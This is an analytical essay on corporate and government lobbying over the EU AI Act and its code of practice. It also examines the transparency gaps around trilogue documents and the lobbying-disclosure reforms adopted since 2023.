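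The main rival explanation for the late attempt to weaken the rules is pressure from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. On 10 November 2023 they refused to accept binding rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and how it was tested. They would face no sanctions at first. The three governments saw the risk as lying "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as Google had argued in July 2022.

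These governments also had companies of their own to protect. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, had twelve high-level meetings with the German government between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founder of and adviser to Mistral, Aleph Alpha's French counterpart. He sat on a French government committee on generative AI alongside Mistral's Arthur Mensch. O wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging.

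The evidence of access, motive and timing is stronger for these two firms than for any of the Big Tech companies. But a government that wants a national AI champion needs little persuading, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the start-ups' ties to American technology, including an investment in Mistral by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, but these ties don't show that Big Tech directed the French or German position. The three governments lost on the main point, since the Act has two tiers and allows fines, but they did get a code that developers can use to show that they comply.

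Some lawmakers may simply have found the use-based argument convincing, as the Commission had in 2021. Others clearly didn't, including the co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache. In the *Information Age* article *EU AI Act met with claims of stifled innovation*, he dismisses the 2023 letter from 150 European companies as the result of "the aggressive lobby of a few".

Researchers have so far done little to separate these explanations. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) states that Google and Microsoft influenced the EU's position, but it cites Schyns for this claim and so adds no independent evidence. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examines the preferences of companies and other non-state actors, not whose preferences prevailed. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the Act with earlier and later EU texts and warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry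 comes to steer its own regulator. Their method can show shared ideas, but not which company persuaded which official.

### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties. The evidence of influence is stronger here, because readers can follow the changes from draft to draft. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording in confidential papers. The companies asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the drafters did so in the third draft. The same draft replaced the copyright checks on other companies' datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Model developers also had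 their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, and about 350 other organisations could not attend them.

Several of the Act's negotiators objected to the draft code. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) joined shadow rapporteurs and a representative of the Spanish presidency in urging Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to reject a code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Their protest suggests that the draft had moved away from the deal they had struck. The developers' lobbying was one pressure among several. The US government also attacked the code, and the Commission had by then made competitiveness a priority.

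In July 2025 Google agreed to sign the finished code but warned about copyright, trade secrets and delays, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025). Iyer's *Google says it will sign EU's AI code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused and called the EU's approach "overreach". The same month, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. BeBeez lists Mistral's founders among the signatories and says the request covered the duties for general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission did not agree to a general delay, and the duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

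The AI omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). In the hiring example, the delay reverses the order that Google and Microsoft wanted in 2022. Google already has duties for its model, while the firm that sells the ranking program has another year before the high-risk requirements apply.

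Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three non-profit groups, two MEPs and several researchers called for full enforcement. They complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check.

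## Whether stricter transparency rules are the answer

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want the EU to tighten its lobbying rules, and most of their demands grew out of obstacles they met in their own research. They also want officials and MEPs to meet with Big Tech less often. The two demands need different arguments, because disclosure lets outsiders see who lobbied, while limiting meetings changes whom lawmakers hear from.

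### What the researchers could not see

Until November 2023, the European Parliament only recommended that most MEPs publish their lobby meetings, according to the old text in its *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure* (2023). Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs were required to publish theirs, but this requirement worked badly. Two shadow rapporteurs, Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, reported nothing even after Corporate Europe Observatory had contacted them, according to Schyns. Nobody in their political group, Identity and Democracy, had declared any meetings on AI. Assistants did not have to report their meetings.

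The two groups tried to fill some of these gaps with tips. In February 2023, with support from MEPs in four political groups, they launched LobbyLeaks, a website where people could submit information about dubious lobbying by the five Big Tech companies, as Agence Europe reported.

The Council was even harder to investigate, because its diplomats had no such duty and many national governments have no usable lobby register. The French and Czech representations in Brussels, which chaired the Council's talks in 2022, did not answer Schyns's request for comment.

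Entries in the Transparency Register are little checked. Bank and colleagues warned that the entries also often leave out lobbying of national governments on EU laws, and that some figures are one or two years old. They asked for a "much stronger and better equipped" register, and for more openness in the Council and the member states.

They also wanted think tanks to disclose their funders. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank active on digital policy, long did not disclose its own. It listed them, including all five Big Tech companies, only after the two groups publicly questioned its ties. However, funding does not determine what a think tank writes. Bank's team found links between the Centre on Regulation in Europe and eight of the ten biggest digital lobby spenders, yet called its study of the EU's digital markets law "rather balanced".

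The demand for stricter revolving-door rules, which govern moves between public office and lobbying, has a similar origin. Schyns reports that three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had previously worked for a public body. Aura Salla joined Meta as a lobbyist three months after leaving the Commission, and was in contact with Commission officials again after a one-year cooling-off period. The complaint is about the rule itself, since Schyns does not accuse Salla of breaking one. Bank and colleagues wanted an independent ethics committee that could investigate and impose sanctions.

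### The fight over trilogue documents

The groups had first-hand experience of trilogue secrecy from an earlier law, the Digital Markets Act. On 7 February 2022, together with the German transparency platform FragDenStaat and the Dutch research centre SOMO, they asked the Parliament for the latest four-column document, the working table used in trilogues. The Parliament sent a link to an outdated version. The applicants asked again, the Parliament missed its extended deadline, and the document arrived on 27 April, about a month after negotiators had agreed on the law.

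The four organisations took the case to the European Ombudsman a year later, in LobbyControl's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2023). At a meeting recorded by the European Ombudsman (2023), Parliament officials blamed an unexplained error, a shortage of staff and the complainant's own social media campaign, which had helped to bring in 65 requests about the same law. They also had to consult the Commission and the Council, one of which had reservations about releasing the document during the talks.

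Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, was not convinced. In her *Decision on how the European Parliament dealt with a request* (24 July 2023), she pointed out that handling many requests for the same document should not take much extra work. The Parliament had also waited until two days before its first deadline to consult the other institutions. She found that the delay was maladministration but saw no evidence that it was deliberate.

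O'Reilly wrote that the Parliament "should consider publishing such documents proactively, whenever possible", referring to four-column documents. In a press release, Corporate Europe Observatory shortened this to a call to publish them proactively. Her wording, however, allows the Parliament to consider publication and decide against it.

According to the press release, the two groups handed over a petition with more than 17,100 signatures to Katarina Barley, a vice-president of the Parliament. The signatories wanted an end to secret trilogue meetings and prompt publication of each new four-column document. In the petition, which Corporate Europe Observatory reproduces, they also claimed that the EU "has so far refused to release documents" despite a court ruling in 2018. This is an exaggeration. Parliament officials told the Ombudsman's staff that, when the groups applied, the Parliament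 had not refused a request of this kind since 2018. The groups still have a strong complaint, because they received their document too late to use it.

### Microsoft's paper and Meta's table

Corporate Europe Observatory believes that secrecy gave Microsoft an advantage in the AI Act talks. The first public report of the plan for a top tier of "very capable foundation models" appeared on 17 October 2023. In an "updated position" dated 13 October, Microsoft had already asked governments for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory took this as a clear sign of "insider knowledge of the trilogue discussions".

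Microsoft could have arrived at its wording without a leak, so the dates don't prove there was one. The Parliament's June text was already layered, and in early September Google had asked for rules that covered "only the most capable foundation models" in high-risk uses. The group also refers to emails but quotes only the position paper.

A leak is still plausible. The negotiators had met on 2–3 October, officials in 27 governments were following the talks, and Microsoft had some reason to update its position that week. A message from Microsoft mentioning details of the draft tier before 17 October would be much better evidence. Companies were not the only ones with access to leaks. In 2022 the complainant in the Digital Markets Act case cited "leaked documents" to show that the Parliament's version was out of date. But a company with a large Brussels office probably hears more than a small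 NGO does. Publication would give both the same text on the same day, which is a good reason to publish regardless of what Microsoft knew.

Meta contributed a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' four-column document. The column for the draft compromise instead contained "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. A busy official could copy the wording straight into a national position.

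Corporate Europe Observatory convincingly presents the table as a sign of Meta's resources, since few NGOs could spare lawyers to redraft so much of a bill. The table is not evidence of a leak, because Meta could have filled the first three columns with the institutions' starting positions, which the European Ombudsman notes are public. Meta had replaced the fourth column, the secret part of the real document, with its own proposals.

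### Objections to disclosure

An EU official, speaking anonymously to Schyns, argued that the EU cannot regulate national diplomats' contacts with lobbyists because those contacts fall within the "hard core" of each state's sovereignty. This is an objection to an EU rule, and it gives governments no reason to keep their contacts secret. They could adopt their own disclosure rules, as Bank and colleagues had in effect proposed when they called for more transparency at member state level. Sweden released the Microsoft and Meta papers during the trilogues, and the negotiators still reached a deal in December.

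The Council made a more practical objection to publishing negotiating texts, arguing in court that governments could not easily retreat from a position once the public knew about it. *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that wants the documents published, recounts how the EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2018. The judges thought the public "perfectly capable of understanding" that whoever makes a proposal may later change it.

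The judges were right that voters can follow a negotiation, but this doesn't fully answer the Council's objection. A concession may hurt a minister politically precisely because voters understand it. Publication could also push the real bargaining into phone calls and leave less in the official document. These are stronger reasons to allow some private conversation than to withhold a written compromise that well-connected lobbyists may already have seen.

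ClientEarth adds that published positions would make it harder for governments to abandon a deal they had accepted, or to blame Brussels for it at home. On this view, publication is partly meant to reduce governments' flexibility.

### What has changed since 2023

The EU institutions have since closed several of the gaps that the researchers met, mostly by requiring more people to report their meetings.

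| Area | Early 2023 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| MEPs | Duty to publish lobby meetings only for rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs | Duty for all MEPs from November 2023 |
| Parliament staff | No duty for managers | Duty for managers, down to team leaders, from September 2025 |
| Commission | Duty for about 400 senior people | Duty for all managers, down to heads of unit, from January 2025, with published minutes |
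| Transparency Register | Registration required for meetings with commissioners and their personal staff | Registration also required for meetings with all Commission managers |
| Council diplomats | No duty to declare contacts | Not part of these reforms |
| Four-column documents | Available on request, often late | Parliament's call for publication in March 2026 |

The Parliament adopted its reform on 13 September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, as it announced in *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. The reform was a response to "Qatargate", a scandal over alleged bribery of MEPs by foreign governments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs strengthen internal rules on transparency and integrity*. Little of the credit for it therefore belongs to the groups' work on AI.

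Parliament's new rules do meet several of the groups' complaints. MEPs must also publish meetings with representatives of non-EU governments, which would now include a meeting with an American diplomat about the AI Act. Reports must include a list of outside suggestions. The news site European Interest reported that the committee draft covered assistants who stand in for an MEP at a meeting. The full Parliament hardly changed that draft, so assistants have probably lost this part of their exemption. The new revolving-door rule only bars MEPs from dealing with former MEPs who left less than six months ago, so it would not have affected Salla, who came from the Commission.

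The Commission's new rules may be more useful to researchers because they cover what people said in meetings. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) requires managers to publish minutes within two weeks, including the main points raised and the positions expressed. In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory had to use freedom-of-information requests to get such minutes.

The decision does not cover meetings with foreign diplomats, so the meeting with American diplomats would not have to be disclosed. It also exempts meetings at which someone supplies facts, data or expertise that the Commission has specifically requested. A company that gives its views at policymakers' request, as OpenAI said it had, could now fall under this exemption if the request was specific enough.

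Officials below head of unit do much of the detailed work but have no duty to report meetings with lobbyists. Daniel Freund, a German Green MEP, wants the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists to cover all Commission staff who work on political matters. He also complained that the EU's new ethics body had yet to start work. The published minutes leave out lobbyists' names, so a reader can learn that Meta attended a meeting but not whether its lobbyist used to work for the Commission. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to bring back the option of asking lobbyists to disclose their names, for example when someone requests the documents.

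Access to documents has improved much less. In October 2025 the Commission formally withdrew two old proposals to revise the EU's 2001 access law. The European Parliament regretted the withdrawal in *Public access to documents* (2026), a resolution adopted on 10 March. The resolution notes that the Commission missed the legal deadline in 85 per cent of the cases reviewed, and records concerns that the Commission's 2024 internal rules define a "document" too narrowly. Corporate Europe Observatory got its best evidence through document requests, so these problems could make its 2023 investigation harder to repeat.

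In the same non-binding resolution, MEPs criticised the Council for refusing access to four-column documents and trilogue minutes, and urged it to publish each government's position on draft laws. The Parliament would also need to change its own practice. In 2023 its officials told the Ombudsman's staff that systematic publication would require a decision by the Bureau, the Parliament's internal governing body. ClientEarth was still asking for that decision in May 2025.

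ClientEarth's experience suggests that the problem persists. On 30 January 2024 it asked the Council for the dates and agendas of the trilogues on a packaging law. The Council replied on 13 March, nine days after the deal. The agendas listed the topics partly by row number in the four-column document, which ClientEarth could not see.

### Limits on Big Tech's access

Even if the institutions published every draft on the day it changed, Meta could assign more people to read it than a digital rights group could. Corporate Europe Observatory admits in its report on the trilogues that rights advocates "struggle to compete" with work like Meta's table.

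Technical standards present the same problem. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the AI Act, so the people who write them have a lot of influence. CEN-CENELEC, the organisations in charge of the standards, told Schyns that they do not publish participants' names. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also send consultants, who do not have to reveal their clients, and that most NGOs lack the time and money to take part. Disclosure would reveal the consultants' clients, but it would not give NGOs the resources to participate.

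This helps explain why the groups want more than transparency. In 2021 they suggested that the Commission and the Parliament could limit lobby meetings whenever one side had too many. By November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory had gone further. It compared Big Tech with the tobacco industry, which it said lawmakers had excluded because the industry's interests conflict with public health. It argued that Big Tech "cannot be seen as just another stakeholder" because its business model conflicts with the public interest.

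The tobacco comparison works best for rules that threaten a company's main source of profit, such as a ban on ads based on online tracking. It works less well for the AI Act. Health policy aims to reduce smoking, whereas the EU wants people to use AI, only more safely. Lawmakers also needed facts about training and testing that only the developers had. Even tobacco companies are not shut out completely, since under the guidelines to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments should meet them openly and only when regulation strictly requires it.

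A ban would also be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's treaty obligation to "consult widely" before it proposes a law, which the Commission cites in its decision on lobby meetings. Companies that would have to follow the AI Act have an obvious claim to be heard, but that does not justify the imbalance in 2023, when senior Commission officials met companies about AI seven times as often as they met civil society.

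A limit on the number of meetings is easier to defend than a ban, but it would not distinguish between large and small firms. Under a rule of equal numbers, those officials would have had to cut 84 business meetings to 12, unless more civil society groups had found the staff to attend. European start-ups and small software firms would have lost meetings along with Google. Bank and colleagues also proposed a milder measure, that officials should "proactively seek out" small firms, independent academics and local groups. Officials could do this without a new law and without turning anyone away, but it would take time, and they would not have to act on what they heard.
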